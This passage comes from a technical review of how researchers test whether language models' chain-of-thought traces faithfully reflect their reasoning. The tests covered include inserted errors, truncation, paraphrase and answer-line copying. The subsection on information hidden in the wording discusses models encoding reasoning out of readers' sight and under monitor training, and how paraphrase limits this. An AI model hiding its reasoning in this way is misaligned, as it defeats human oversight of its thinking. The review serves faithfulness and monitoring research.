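Other experiments found much weaker recovery. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, inserted passages of bad reasoning into five models trained on R1's output. Some passages were complete wrong solutions from a weaker model. Others were uninformative, answered an unrelated question, or answered a slightly altered version of the original question. Every type lowered accuracy. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after wrong solutions helped considerably, but accuracy stayed well below its level when the models reasoned from scratch. A complete wrong solution also states a wrong answer, so it can mislead the model more than a single arithmetic error does.

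Yang and colleagues also asked the models to judge the same passages without solving the problem. Most of the models easily identified unrelated reasoning as unhelpful, yet they often continued it when it appeared in their own trace. Larger models did this more than smaller ones when the unrelated passage was short. So a changed answer does not show that the model was unable to identify the bad reasoning, because a model can identify it and still fail to recover from it.

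*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) studied four open models that are not specialised for reasoning, including Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4. Even when told where the error was, the models solved fewer than 40% of the problems. For models like these, an unchanged answer is less likely to mean that the model repaired the mistake.

Recovery from an inserted error is also a poor guide to how a model handles its own mistakes. In the GSM8K runs without inserted errors, 17.5% of R1-8B's traces reached a wrong conclusion, and the response recovered in only about one in nine of those cases. This must be partly because a model's own mistakes tend to occur on problems it finds hard, while researchers can insert a mistake into a problem it finds easy. Training on inserted errors does not seem to teach models to correct their own. *Synthetic Error Injection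 Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) found that such training fell short even with a set of errors designed to cover the plausible ones.

### Cutting the trace after the mistake

In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, the model has no chance to write a correction, because the researchers delete everything after the false step. They measure how much of the model's preference for the right answer disappears. A model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, before turning the scores into probabilities. If m is the logit of the correct answer minus the highest logit of any other token, the measure is

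NLDD = 100 × (m with the clean trace − m with the corrupted trace) / |m with the clean trace|

A fall in m from 4 to 1 gives an NLDD of 75, and a rise from 4 to 6 gives −50. (The paper first divides each m by a constant for the model to make models comparable, but the constant cancels out of this formula.)

For example, the researchers changed "15 × 2 = 30" to "15 × 2 = 32", or "Every wumpus is a zumpus" to "No wumpus is a zumpus". They kept an edit only if it changed the length by at most two tokens and did not make the text much less predictable to the model under test. These limits make their contrast class more uniform than the one from 2023. They used 100 problems per task and kept only those that the model answered correctly with a clean trace.

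| Model | GSM8K | PrOntoQA (logic with invented categories) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7 | 20.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 96.1 | 84.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 61.5 | −52.5 |

Gemma got 99% of the PrOntoQA questions right, and its preference for the right answer became stronger when the researchers corrupted the trace. They conclude that Gemma's answer does not functionally depend on its reasoning. The negative score doesn't support this conclusion, because the score would have been close to zero if Gemma had ignored the trace. A score of −52.5 means that using the clean trace rather than the corrupted one weakened Gemma's preference for the right answer, which is also a causal effect.

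The paper acknowledges that the deletion creates another ambiguity. A low score at some step may mean that the model made little use of the step, or that the earlier steps were already enough for it to answer. The score isolates the effect of the mistake only if the clean trace stops at the same step. If the clean trace continues to the end, the comparison combines the effect of the false step with the effect of losing all the later ones.

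The position of the mistake also matters. The paper reports that corruption has its greatest effect 70% to 85% of the way through a trace and that later steps contribute little. In its individual results, the step with the greatest effect varies more widely, from step 5 of 8 for DeepSeek on GSM8K to the last of 16 steps for two models on PrOntoQA.

### Swapping in a retrieved statement

Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, took replacement sentences from a collection of about 350,000 facts and arithmetic equations instead of having a model invent mistakes. For each step of a trace, their program finds the group of statements closest to the step's topic and picks the least similar statement in that group. The model then rewrites the statement in the style of the original step. The score is the drop in the log-probability of the original answer:

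sᵢ = log P(a | q, r) − log P(a | q, r with step i replaced)

A score of 1 means that the answer became about 2.7 times less likely. The main text describes the replacement as an irrelevant fact, but the rewriting prompt calls for a contradiction of the original step. These are different contrast cases, because an irrelevant fact mostly removes information, while a contradiction gives the model something false to use.

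Swaroop and colleagues calculated the score with the later steps regenerated and with the original later steps kept. They also measured the effect of cutting the trace just before step i. The results for GSM8K, before any training to raise the score, were:

| Model | Later steps regenerated | Later steps kept | Trace cut before the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1.16 | 1.10 | 3.95 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.58 | 0.43 | 3.47 |
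| Qwen3-4B | 0.59 | 0.30 | 2.54 |

Here truncation has the larger effect, the reverse of the 2023 result, and the same was true for all three models on the two other tasks. The setup may explain this. GSM8K has no answer options, so after a cut the model must produce a number immediately, whereas after a swap it can work out the rest or read it in the original steps. The outcome measure also differs, since log-probability is sensitive to smaller changes than a count of changed answers. So neither truncation nor an inserted mistake is the stronger test in general.

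In these evaluations, the models always chose the most probable next token, so regenerating from an unedited step should reproduce the original text. A separate control is therefore largely unnecessary, because chance variation can't explain the scores. A small edit can still lead to very different text later.

Swaroop and colleagues found that when a score was below 0.5, the model had typically ignored the replacement or corrected it, but the score alone does not distinguish the two. Comparing scores with the later steps kept and with them regenerated can sometimes help. On SVAMP, a set of short arithmetic problems, regenerating the later steps lowered Mistral-7B's score from 2.05 to 1.04, as one would expect if the model was repairing the mistake.

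LIFT is also a training method that uses the score to choose examples. Swaroop and colleagues trained the models on traces in which the replacement had made the original answer less likely, and left out those in which it had made little difference. They also made the regenerated text more random so that the models would be less likely to return to the original answer. After training, Qwen3-8B's score on GSM8K rose from 0.58 to 1.33, while its accuracy went from 90% to 87%, a difference within the margin of error. In a version without training on correct answers, the score reached 3.14 and accuracy fell to 39%.

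Training of this kind could raise the score by teaching a model to follow false statements that it would otherwise have corrected. That would make the model less reliable without making its traces a better account of how it works. But the effect of truncation also increased, from 3.47 to 4.66 for Qwen3-8B, and a truncated trace contains no false statement to follow. So at least part of the change seems to be that the model depends more on having the reasoning at all.

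## Paraphrase

A good paraphrase changes the wording of a trace but keeps its content, so researchers count a changed answer against faithfulness. They score inserted mistakes the opposite way, because a mistake changes the content while keeping most of the wording.

The reason for the reversal is that people read a trace for its content. If the model answers (D) after the original Huhulian trace and (B) after a reworded version, the wording affected the answer in a way an ordinary reader would miss.

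The contrastive account makes the difference explicit, although the test papers do not use it. Let m be the content of the trace and w its wording:

Effect of a mistake = P(a | q, m, w) − P(a | q, m*, w*)

Effect of a paraphrase = P(a | q, m, w) − P(a | q, m, w*)

Inserting a mistake into a chain of thought changes its content but also its wording, so this test alone cannot show that the content made the difference. Paraphrasing helps separate the two because it changes the wording and keeps the content. If paraphrasing has almost no effect, the effect of a mistake probably comes from the change in content.

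### Information hidden in the wording

The test checks for encoded reasoning, in which a model stores useful information in its text in a form people would not understand. *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* suggests, for example, that a model could record one bit of information by choosing between a bulleted and a numbered list, then use that bit later in the trace.

Lanham and colleagues describe two ways that training on human ratings might produce encoded reasoning. The ratings might favour short answers as well as correct ones, which would encourage a model to pack more information into fewer words. They might also discourage some kinds of reasoning, which would encourage a model to disguise that reasoning.

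Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, showed that models can be trained to improve their performance with encoded reasoning. Under the right conditions, paraphrasing limited even their best encoding schemes to 3 bits of information per kilobyte of text. At that rate, the Huhulian trace, which has about 200 characters, could hold about 0.6 bits, less than the 2.3 bits needed to pick one of five options. But a trace of 50,000 characters could hold 150 bits.

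There is less evidence that a model can hide reasoning in text that looks normal. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026) distinguishes this from hiding a known message in other text and from reasoning in an obviously unreadable code. Both had emerged when earlier researchers trained models against a monitor. According to the paper, there was no known earlier demonstration of reasoning hidden in normal-looking text.

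### The 2023 result

Lanham and colleagues reworded the first sentence of a trace, then the first two, and so on, and let the assistant regenerate the rest each time. They told the paraphrasing model to convey "exactly the same information" in different words. They avoided rewording whole traces because the last sentences almost always state the answer, which the assistant would have repeated.

Accuracy with paraphrased traces closely matched that with the original traces on almost all tasks, however much of the trace was reworded. The paper concludes that the wording is unlikely to hold information responsible for the accuracy gain.

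That conclusion depends mostly on AQuA, the only task where a trace raised accuracy by more than 5 points. On the other tasks, there was little or no gain that hidden information could explain.

Lanham and colleagues also measured how often the paraphrased trace led to the same answer as the original. When they reworded only the first sentence, the assistant wrote most of the trace afresh and could reach a different answer by chance. Rewording more sentences leaves less for the assistant to write, so agreement should rise if the answer depends on the content. If the wording held a message, more rewording would destroy more of it, and agreement should stay flat or fall.

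Agreement rose smoothly for most tasks and trace lengths, though it was slightly flatter at first for six-sentence traces on AQuA and LogiQA. For AQuA, the truncation results suggest this was because the assistant rarely settled on its answer before the last two sentences, so holding the early ones fixed would not have made its original answer much more likely, whatever their wording.

### Why an unused trace passes

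A model that ignores its trace also passes this test. GPT-4's accuracy on addition barely changed when Fu and colleagues randomised its traces, so paraphrasing them would probably have made little difference either. A pass is evidence of faithfulness only if another test shows that the model uses the trace.

A code based on meaning could also survive paraphrasing. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) raises the possibility that a model gives the content of its words a secret second interpretation. If an example about birds meant option (B) to the model, a paraphrase would still mention birds and so preserve the code.

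To separate these cases, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, compare the original trace with no trace, a paraphrase and an equally long trace from an unrelated task. They expect the following changes in the probability of the original answer:

| Kind of reasoning | No trace | Paraphrase | Unrelated trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Falls | No change | Falls |
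| Encoded | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Internalised: the model computes while writing text that does not express the computation | Falls | No change | No change |
| Post-hoc | No change | Unpredictable | Unpredictable |

The paraphrase column is the same for healthy and internalised reasoning, so only the unrelated trace tells them apart.

If p is the probability of the answer with the original trace and p* its probability with the paraphrase, their paraphrase score is

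(log p* − log p) / −(log p* + log p)

The score is 0 if the paraphrase makes no difference and approaches −1 as p* approaches 0. It is very sensitive to small changes in probability when the model is nearly certain. A fall from 0.95 to 0.60 and a fall from 0.999 to 0.99 both score −0.82, although the second would hardly ever change the answer. A researcher therefore needs the probabilities as well as the score.

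Liu and colleagues checked the score on models they had trained to encode their reasoning. They trained Olmo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, on 5,000 traces per task in which a fixed codebook replaced numbers and important words. The score distinguished the encoded models from healthy ones on all three tasks, although the signal weakened later in training on one of them. The score can therefore detect a code that depends on exact words, the kind a paraphrase is most likely to break.

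### Paraphrase tests on reasoning models

Reasoning models often write remarks such as "wait" or "let me check" in their traces. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) took 600 maths problems that nine open models had all solved. They cut each trace at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and altered the part they kept in one of seven ways. The model that wrote the trace then continued it eight times.

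The models usually recovered, even from false facts and unrelated text. Paraphrase caused the most consistent drop in correct answers, although most models still did well. The comparison isn't quite fair, because paraphrase rewrote everything before the cut, while the other six edits changed only the last step.

Paraphrasing also made the traces sound more confident. In unedited traces, about 15.3% of sentences expressed doubt. That share fell to 6.8% in the paraphrased openings and 7.6% in the text the models wrote next, which suggests they copied the new style. Seven of the nine models wrote shorter traces, by 22% to 62%. The other two wrote much longer ones, but one of them, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, did so after every kind of edit.

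Noticing the rewording probably did not cause the models to change their answers. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four recent reasoning models could find a paraphrased step in their trace when told there was one. On a set of difficult exam questions, their accuracy was in the low single digits. When the change was an irrelevant extra step, they found it between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time.

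Another approach is to paraphrase each paragraph as the model writes, so that it never reads its own wording. But this can disrupt the model for reasons other than the changed wording. In an exploratory run for *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, asking a Claude model to divide its thoughts into tagged blocks, without any paraphrasing, lowered its accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, by 7%.

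The main experiment in that post used training to avoid this problem. The researchers took 10,000 correct maths traces from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase them. They then trained the underlying base model on either the originals or the paraphrases. Its accuracy on MATH was almost the same in both cases, so they concluded that encoded reasoning did not play a significant role there.

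The base model could still have learned a reworded version of a code. In reply to this objection, the experimenter estimated that paraphrasing broke at least 20% of any link between wording and later reasoning. If accuracy falls in proportion, encoded reasoning could account for at most five times the observed gap, or about 7 percentage points, whereas the whole trace raised accuracy by more than 50 points. The experimenter called this a rough argument, because a small part of the reasoning might produce most of the gain.

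*Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models* (Mousavi, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports "near-perfect consistency" after paraphrasing for two models that answer questions about sound recordings. The same models changed their answers much more often after truncation, mistakes or filler, so they do not seem to have ignored their traces. However, the paper does not report removing sentences that state the answer. Such sentences could explain both the consistency after paraphrasing and the changes after truncation, so this evidence is weaker than the 2023 result.

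### When a paraphrase changes the reasoning

All these tests assume that the paraphrase keeps the content, but machine paraphrases sometimes change it. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an audit of 400 paraphrased questions, of which 13 (3.25%) had different numbers from the original. A paraphrase can also do some of the reasoning. One replaced "five pen pals and stopped writing to two" with "the remaining 3", which does the subtraction for the model. A paraphrase of the first two Huhulian sentences could similarly state that 7.2% of Huhulians own at least four TVs, which is true but is the result of a multiplication the model had not yet done.

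An unchanged answer also doesn't show that a paraphrase kept the content. Changing "24%" to "about a quarter" loses information, but the model may still choose 7.2%, as with the earlier edit to 25%.

Paraphrases of hesitation are harder to classify. In one of the Claude traces, the model correctly worked out that the cosecant of 330° is −2, then wrote "Actually, hang on. Let me double-check this computation." The paraphrase began "This is wrong." That turned a doubt into a false statement about a correct calculation, which is closer to an inserted mistake than to a paraphrase. A model trained on such paraphrases learned to do the same. It calculated the sine and cosine of 330° correctly, wrote "This is wrong", and then claimed that the cosine should be negative.

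Von Recum and colleagues compared 100 paraphrased traces with the originals by hand and concluded that the paraphrases preserved the content, yet expressions of doubt had fallen by more than half. Both findings can be correct if phrases like "let me check" count only as style, since they add no facts to the calculation. But there is a good case for counting them as content, because they show a reader that the model is unsure and may be about to check its work.

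How to score the drop in correct answers depends on whether hesitation is style or content. If it is style, the drop counts against faithfulness, because the model depended on something other than the content. If it is content, the drop shows that the model uses a part of the trace that anyone can read. Resck and colleagues count answers changed by a paraphrase as reliance on the trace. By the same reasoning, this is reasonable if the paraphrases lost content, but not if they changed only the wording.

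A researcher could test the role of hesitation by comparing paraphrases that keep it with paraphrases that remove it. Von Recum and colleagues tried something similar on logic problems by adding "Wait" after each edit. Adding "Wait" raised the share of problems that the models usually got right by 3.0 percentage points after a paraphrase early in the trace, and by 3.2 points after an early insertion of unrelated encyclopedia text. The insertion had not removed hesitation from the rest of the trace, so "Wait" seems to help models recover from several kinds of edit. The result therefore does not show that lost hesitation caused the drop after paraphrasing.

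## Traces that state their own answer

The Huhulian trace ends by naming choice (D). Suppose a researcher changes 24% to 20% in the second sentence, leaves the rest of the trace alone and asks for the answer. A model could copy (D) from the last sentence and give the same answer, even if it had needed the 24% figure to arrive at (D).

In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) argues that this problem distorts many corruption tests. Solutions in benchmarks such as GSM8K often end with a line like "The answer is 18", so a test may reveal where the answer appears in the text rather than which steps produced it. Garcia, an independent researcher, mostly gave small open models prewritten solutions to GSM8K problems and asked for the final answer.

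### Corrupting one third at a time

Garcia put errors into the first, middle or last third of each solution and left the other two thirds unchanged. A second version of the test replaced the answer line with a sentence that contained no answer. These are the accuracies for Qwen 2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters:

| Solution | Uncorrupted | First third corrupted | Middle third corrupted | Last third corrupted | Question only |
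|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With answer line | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Answer line replaced | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.06 |

The answer line accounts for most of the drop from corrupting the last third of the trace. Removing the line shrinks that drop from 0.76 to 0.04, and corrupting the middle third then does slightly more damage, whereas with the line in place only the last third seems to matter.

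Garcia calls this a 19-fold reduction, which is more precise than the data allow. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller drop runs from about 0.008 to 0.072, so the ratio could be anywhere from about 11 to 95. Garcia also describes the comparison as matched, but the first row comes from 100 problems and the second from 300. Neither point threatens the basic result, because the two drops differ so much.

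Garcia also wrote 60 artificial problems whose solutions define their symbols early and do not repeat the answer at the end. On these problems the pattern reversed, and Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.03 when the errors were in the first third but only to 0.70 when they were in the last third. In another run on these problems, accuracy started at 0.17. Adding a line stating the correct answer raised it to 0.57. Adding a line stating a wrong answer lowered it to zero, and the model gave that wrong answer 62% of the time.

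### Crossing the reasoning with the answer line

Another experiment varied the reasoning and the answer line separately, with 300 problems in each condition. Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracies were:

| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Wrong reasoning | 0.95 | 0.02 |

A correct answer line almost completely makes up for wrong reasoning. Garcia concludes that the quality of the reasoning matters far less than the answer line and puts the effect of reasoning quality at 0.05 or less. But that figure comes only from the left column, where the answer line is correct. In the right column, where the answer line is wrong, correct reasoning raises accuracy by 0.38. The pattern was the same for Qwen3-8B, where correct reasoning added about 0.01 when the answer line was correct and 0.31 when it was wrong.

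The Halpern-Pearl definition, which Garcia does not use, can explain why the columns differ. The answer line is a backup for the reasoning, like the repeated 24% figure in the third Huhulian sentence. Damaging the reasoning changes little while the answer line is correct, so the model's dependence on the reasoning becomes visible when the answer line is held at a wrong value. If all four conditions used the same problems, then on at least 38% of them the model, given a wrong answer line, was right after correct reasoning and wrong after bad reasoning. On those problems, the correct reasoning counts as a cause of the right answer, even where the model would have given the same answer with bad reasoning and a correct answer line.

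### Conflicting answers in larger models

Garcia repeated the combination of correct reasoning and a wrong answer line on models of different sizes:

| Model | Accuracy, correct line | Accuracy, wrong line | Gave the wrong line's answer | Accuracy, question only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.06 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 0.99 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
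| Qwen3-8B | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.30 |

The 7B models followed the wrong answer line almost every time, while the 32B model did so once in 100 problems. The 7B models could still use the reasoning. When the answer line was removed, Qwen 2.5-7B got 99% of the answers right, ignoring sign errors.

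The table does not show the steady decline with size that Garcia describes. The 3B model followed the wrong line less often than the 7B models, and the rates for the two 14B Qwen models differ by a factor of eight. Some of this irregularity comes from the prompts. The rate of 1.00 for Qwen 2.5-7B comes from a prompt version with a more strongly worded answer line. With the version used for the two larger Qwen 2.5 models, the 7B model followed the wrong line 59% of the time. The fairest series is therefore 0.59, 0.06 and 0.01, from one model family with 100 problems per model. The decline is still steep, but Garcia in places starts the same series at 1.00 and calls the protocol identical.

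The claim that the position effect also vanishes at 32B has weaker support. For that model, Garcia reports the test on separate thirds only with the answer line replaced, so there is no comparison with the line intact. Both results exist for Qwen3-8B, which was allowed to reason before answering, but they differ in the opposite direction from the one claimed. Corrupting the last third had no effect when the answer line was present and lowered accuracy by about 0.03 when it was not. Garcia still counts this as support.

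The effect also appears when answers are words rather than numbers, as Qwen 2.5-3B followed the wrong line 76% of the time on 150 commonsense questions of this kind. Training a model to follow instructions does not seem to create the effect, because Qwen 2.5-7B followed the wrong line more often without that training (90%) than with it (59%).

### Writing a trace and reading a finished one

As a model writes a trace, the earlier steps can determine the answer line, but a finished trace that a researcher gives the model already contains that line. A step that was essential to writing the trace may therefore have no effect on the answer the model gives after reading it.

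Let s be the earlier steps, s* a corrupted version of them and L the original answer line. If the researcher leaves the answer line in place, the test measures

P(a | q, s, L) − P(a | q, s*, L)

If the model instead writes a new answer line L′ after the corrupted steps, the test measures

P(a | q, s, L) − Σ P(L′ | q, s*) × P(a | q, s*, L′)

where the sum runs over the possible answer lines. Imagine a model that always copies the answer line, and that writes the correct line only 10% of the time after corrupted steps. The first effect is zero, because the model copies L in both cases. The second is 1 − 0.10 = 0.90. Both describe the same model, and a researcher who ran only the first test might conclude that the steps were decoration.

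Garcia tried to observe the writing stage by stopping Qwen 2.5-3B after each step of its own solutions and asking for the answer. Accuracy was 0.02 after one step, 0.14 after two, 0.27 after three and 0.56 at the end. Of the problems the model eventually got right, it answered only 3.5% correctly after the first step. Garcia takes this as evidence that the model computes the answer over the course of the steps.

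If a model can't give the answer when stopped partway through its trace, that is good evidence that it could not state the answer early. It doesn't show which steps the model used, because stopping the model is a truncation test and shows only what the model can do with the text so far. In their study of arithmetic tasks, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) ask when the model settles on its answer and, separately, how strongly the information in the trace affects the answer it gives.

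The results for reading do not seem to depend on whether the model wrote the trace itself. Garcia had Qwen 2.5-3B solve 300 problems, then gave it back its 147 correct solutions with a wrong answer line. The model followed the wrong line 69% of the time, about as often as with prewritten solutions.

A model reading a trace can also ignore the order of its steps. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) randomly shuffled the lines of three models' own traces for problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. Accuracy changed by at most one percentage point for each of the models, which have between 32 and 671 billion parameters. Few of those traces could have been written in the shuffled order, since later lines normally use results from earlier ones.

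This distinction most affects corruption tests that edit one step and keep the ending, such as the step-removal score in FaithCoT-Bench and the version of LIFT that keeps the later steps. That version of LIFT gave much lower scores than cutting the trace short. If those traces state their answers, copying the stated answer could explain part of the gap.

Garcia also claims to have replicated the GSM8K protocol of Lanham and colleagues and reversed its conclusion, but Lanham and colleagues did not include GSM8K in their eight tasks. The assistant they tested rewrote everything after an inserted mistake, so the original answer line did not remain in the input. The criticism fits their truncation test better. On AQuA, the share of unchanged answers stayed low until the last two sentences, and part of the late rise may come from restoring a stated answer rather than a calculation.

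### The question-only control

Garcia recommends that before interpreting a corruption test, researchers measure accuracy with the question alone, record where the trace states its answer, and corrupt every part of the trace instead of only one.

The question-only control checks whether a model needs the trace to answer. Garcia's first set of problems was so easy that models answered many without reasoning. Their answers stayed the same when the trace was corrupted, but that didn't show how they used the trace. Under Garcia's rule, a researcher should continue only if accuracy is significantly higher with the trace than without it.

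The control also helps explain the largest model's results. Qwen 2.5-32B got 30% of the problems right from the question alone, so it might have avoided the wrong answer lines only because it could answer without the reasoning. Garcia therefore looked at the 70 problems the model could not answer unaided. The model followed the wrong line on 1.4% of them and answered 93% correctly, so it must have been getting the answers from the reasoning.

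The control must specify whether the model may write anything before it answers. Given no trace, DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 46% of the AIME problems when Chen and colleagues let it respond freely, and so write a new trace, but none when they made it complete the phrase "Thus, the answer is". Garcia's low question-only scores presumably reflect immediate answers, since Qwen 2.5-3B solved about half of the GSM8K problems when it wrote its own solutions. The low scores show that the model needs some written reasoning, but not that it needs the particular solution in the test.

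Garcia's rule may also exclude too much, because it compares accuracy rather than answers. A researcher following it would probably discard LogiQA, where the trace barely improved the 2023 assistant's accuracy, even though removing the trace changed many answers. Counting how often the answer changes when the trace is removed would avoid this.

### When the replacement sentence has its own effect

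To remove the answer line, Garcia replaced it with "Therefore. Let me verify this computation." After reading this replacement, Phi-3-mini put a minus sign in front of 58 of 100 answers, and its accuracy on the solutions meant to be uncorrupted was only 0.41. Corrupting the last third of each solution raised accuracy to 0.53, apparently because the errors disrupted whatever had been causing the minus signs.

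Qwen 2.5-7B reacted even more strongly, negating 94 of 100 answers. Corrupting the last third of the trace raised its accuracy from 0.06 to 0.16. A researcher looking only at accuracy changes might have concluded that both models reasoned better from damaged text.

In contrastive terms, Garcia meant to compare an answer line with no answer line, but instead compared it with a particular sentence that had an effect of its own. The rows of dots in the filler test caused the same problem.

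Garcia then tried "The calculation above gives the result" in place of the original answer line. Phi-3-mini's accuracy rose to 0.90, and corrupting any third of the solution made almost no difference. With the original, correct answer line, its accuracy had been only 0.34. Garcia suggests that answer text sometimes overrides reasoning, but that cannot explain why a *correct* answer would lower accuracy. The model may have been negating those answers too.

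For Qwen 2.5-7B, accuracy was still only 0.27 with the new sentence, compared with 0.61 for the original solutions. Garcia then looked only at the 76 problems out of 300 that the model got right in both versions. On these, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by 0.97 with the answer line and by 0.11 without it. This selection favours a large difference because it keeps only problems the model had already solved without the line, so Garcia treats the result as secondary.

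The minus signs affect the conflicting-answer experiment less. Garcia counted an answer as following the wrong line even if its sign was reversed. Strict scoring lowers the rate at which Qwen 2.5-7B followed the wrong line from 100% to 30%, but its accuracy is zero either way.

It is less clear which sentence produced the main result for Qwen 2.5-3B. One of Garcia's tables lists it under the "verify" wording with a starting accuracy of 0.96, and another lists it under the neutral wording with 1.00. Whichever table is right, the sentence does not seem to have lowered the model's accuracy much. But in a separate check on 500 problems, three other neutral sentences gave accuracies of 0.75, 0.61 and 0.70, compared with 0.95 for the full solution, so changing only the wording of the neutral sentence moved accuracy by up to 14 points.

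Deleting the line without replacing it would show how much of the drop is due to the replacement. Garcia did this for the commonsense questions, where accuracy was 0.35 after deletion and 0.32 with a neutral sentence in the line's place, so the sentence lowered accuracy only slightly. The same comparison would have been useful for the arithmetic problems.

### Independent evidence

Before Garcia's preprint, *Process or Result?* (2025) had reported that altered ending tokens can lead reasoning models to ignore correct steps earlier in the trace. The closest thing to a replication of Garcia's work is Ming Liu's *The Readout Shortcut* (2026), which appeared in the same month as the preprint and does not cite it.

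Liu tested three models with between 1 and 3 billion parameters on GSM8K, using solutions the models had written themselves. These are the accuracies for Qwen 2.5-1.5B on problems it had originally solved:

| Trace | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Wrong intermediate numbers, correct answer | 1.00 |
| Correct intermediate numbers, wrong answer | 0.08 |
| Correct steps, cut off before the answer first appears | 0.40 |
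| No trace | 0.11 |

The first two rows are consistent with Garcia. The third shows that a wrong answer did more damage than a missing one. In roughly a third of cases, the model could work out the answer from the steps but copied the wrong number when one was present. Working out the answer was usually easy, since about three quarters of the answers it recovered were one operation away from the last visible number.

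Liu also found that the wording around a wrong number at the end of the trace affected how often the Qwen model copied it. Qwen copied the number 89% of the time when it appeared in the phrase "the answer is", 45% when it appeared alone, and 21% when "Note" introduced it. Adding a closing sentence with no number lowered Qwen's accuracy from 1.00 to 0.78, although the right answer was still in the trace. The same sentence barely affected Llama 3.2-1B, so a replacement that is neutral for one model may not be neutral for another.

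The two sets of results diverge for larger models. Liu found that Qwen 2.5-7B copied a wrong final number only 9.5% of the time, but in Garcia's tests the same model followed the wrong line 59% to 100% of the time. The designs may explain this. Liu added the wrong number after a sentence that still gave the right answer, while Garcia replaced the answer line, so only the wrong number was explicitly presented as the answer. A model might follow the wrong answer in the second case but not the first. Until someone runs both designs on the same models, it is unsafe to say at what model size the effect ends.

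Evidence from much larger models partly supports Garcia's view that such models are harder to mislead. Chen and colleagues inserted false answers into traces three times as often as the true answer appeared, and accuracy did not change. But the true answer was still present, so their design is closer to Liu's than to Garcia's. When they replaced every digit in the mathematical traces with a blank symbol, accuracy fell to zero, while replacing the letters slightly improved it. They also include the explicit answer among the content the models needed. A model that ignores a false answer may still be reading the true one from the trace, so editing an early step could leave its answer unchanged for the reason Garcia describes.

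## Would the model have written the corrupted trace?

Garcia's replacement sentence led two models to put minus signs in front of their answers, so they were reacting to the new text as well as to the missing answer line. Researchers who suspect a side effect like this often call the corrupted trace "out of distribution". They may mean any of three things:

- The text is unlike the text the model learned from.
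- The text is off-policy, meaning that this model would not plausibly write it at this point in the trace.
- The text changed the answer because it was strange, and not because of what it said or left out.

None of these implies the others. An encyclopedia sentence about Paris resembles much training text, but a model would rarely write one in the middle of the Huhulian calculation. If a researcher inserts it there and the model still answers 7.2%, the text is off-policy but did not change the answer. A plausible slip in the arithmetic might be fairly likely and still change the answer, because the model calculates with the wrong figure.

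### Comparing the text with the training data

Outside researchers usually can't check the training data, because few developers publish it. Even with the data, they couldn't settle whether the model would have written a given corrupted trace, because hardly any such trace will appear there word for word. They would have to decide which similarities count. For instance, a search might show that rows of dots are common on the web, but not that they are common between a maths question and its answer.

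Researchers therefore use indirect measures. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) compares several ways of removing important words from a model's input. By the paper's measure, erasing or masking the words often made the input out of distribution for an instruction-tuned Gemma model, while replacing them with words from an editing model did not. This suggests that truncation and filler are more likely than a fluent mistake to produce unfamiliar input, although the paper did not test reasoning traces.

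Retraining can show how much the unfamiliarity matters. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) used it on image classifiers in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. A common test of whether certain pixels matter is to blank them out and measure how far accuracy falls, but the classifier wasn't trained on images full of blanks. Hooker and colleagues blanked out pixels in both the training and test images, then trained new models from scratch on the altered training images.

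A classifier that scored 76.68% on ordinary photographs scored 0.5% when a random 90% of the pixels were blanked out. The retrained models scored 63.53% on images altered the same way, so the images still contained enough information for that accuracy, but the original classifier could not use it. Missing information can therefore account for only about 13 points of the 76-point drop.

They also built an artificial dataset with 16 features, of which only four were informative. When they removed the uninformative features first, a model that wasn't retrained quickly lost accuracy, while retrained models lost none until the informative features began to disappear. A corruption test could go wrong in the same way if deleting irrelevant sentences changed the answer by making the trace look odd.

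For a filler test, the equivalent would be to train a language model on questions followed by dots and then an answer. But the retrained model would not be the one whose traces the researcher wanted to understand. Hooker and colleagues accept this limitation for their own method. It is a serious problem for filler, because the transformers that Pfau and colleagues trained on dots learned to compute with them. After retraining, the dots would be familiar to the model but might no longer be a neutral replacement.

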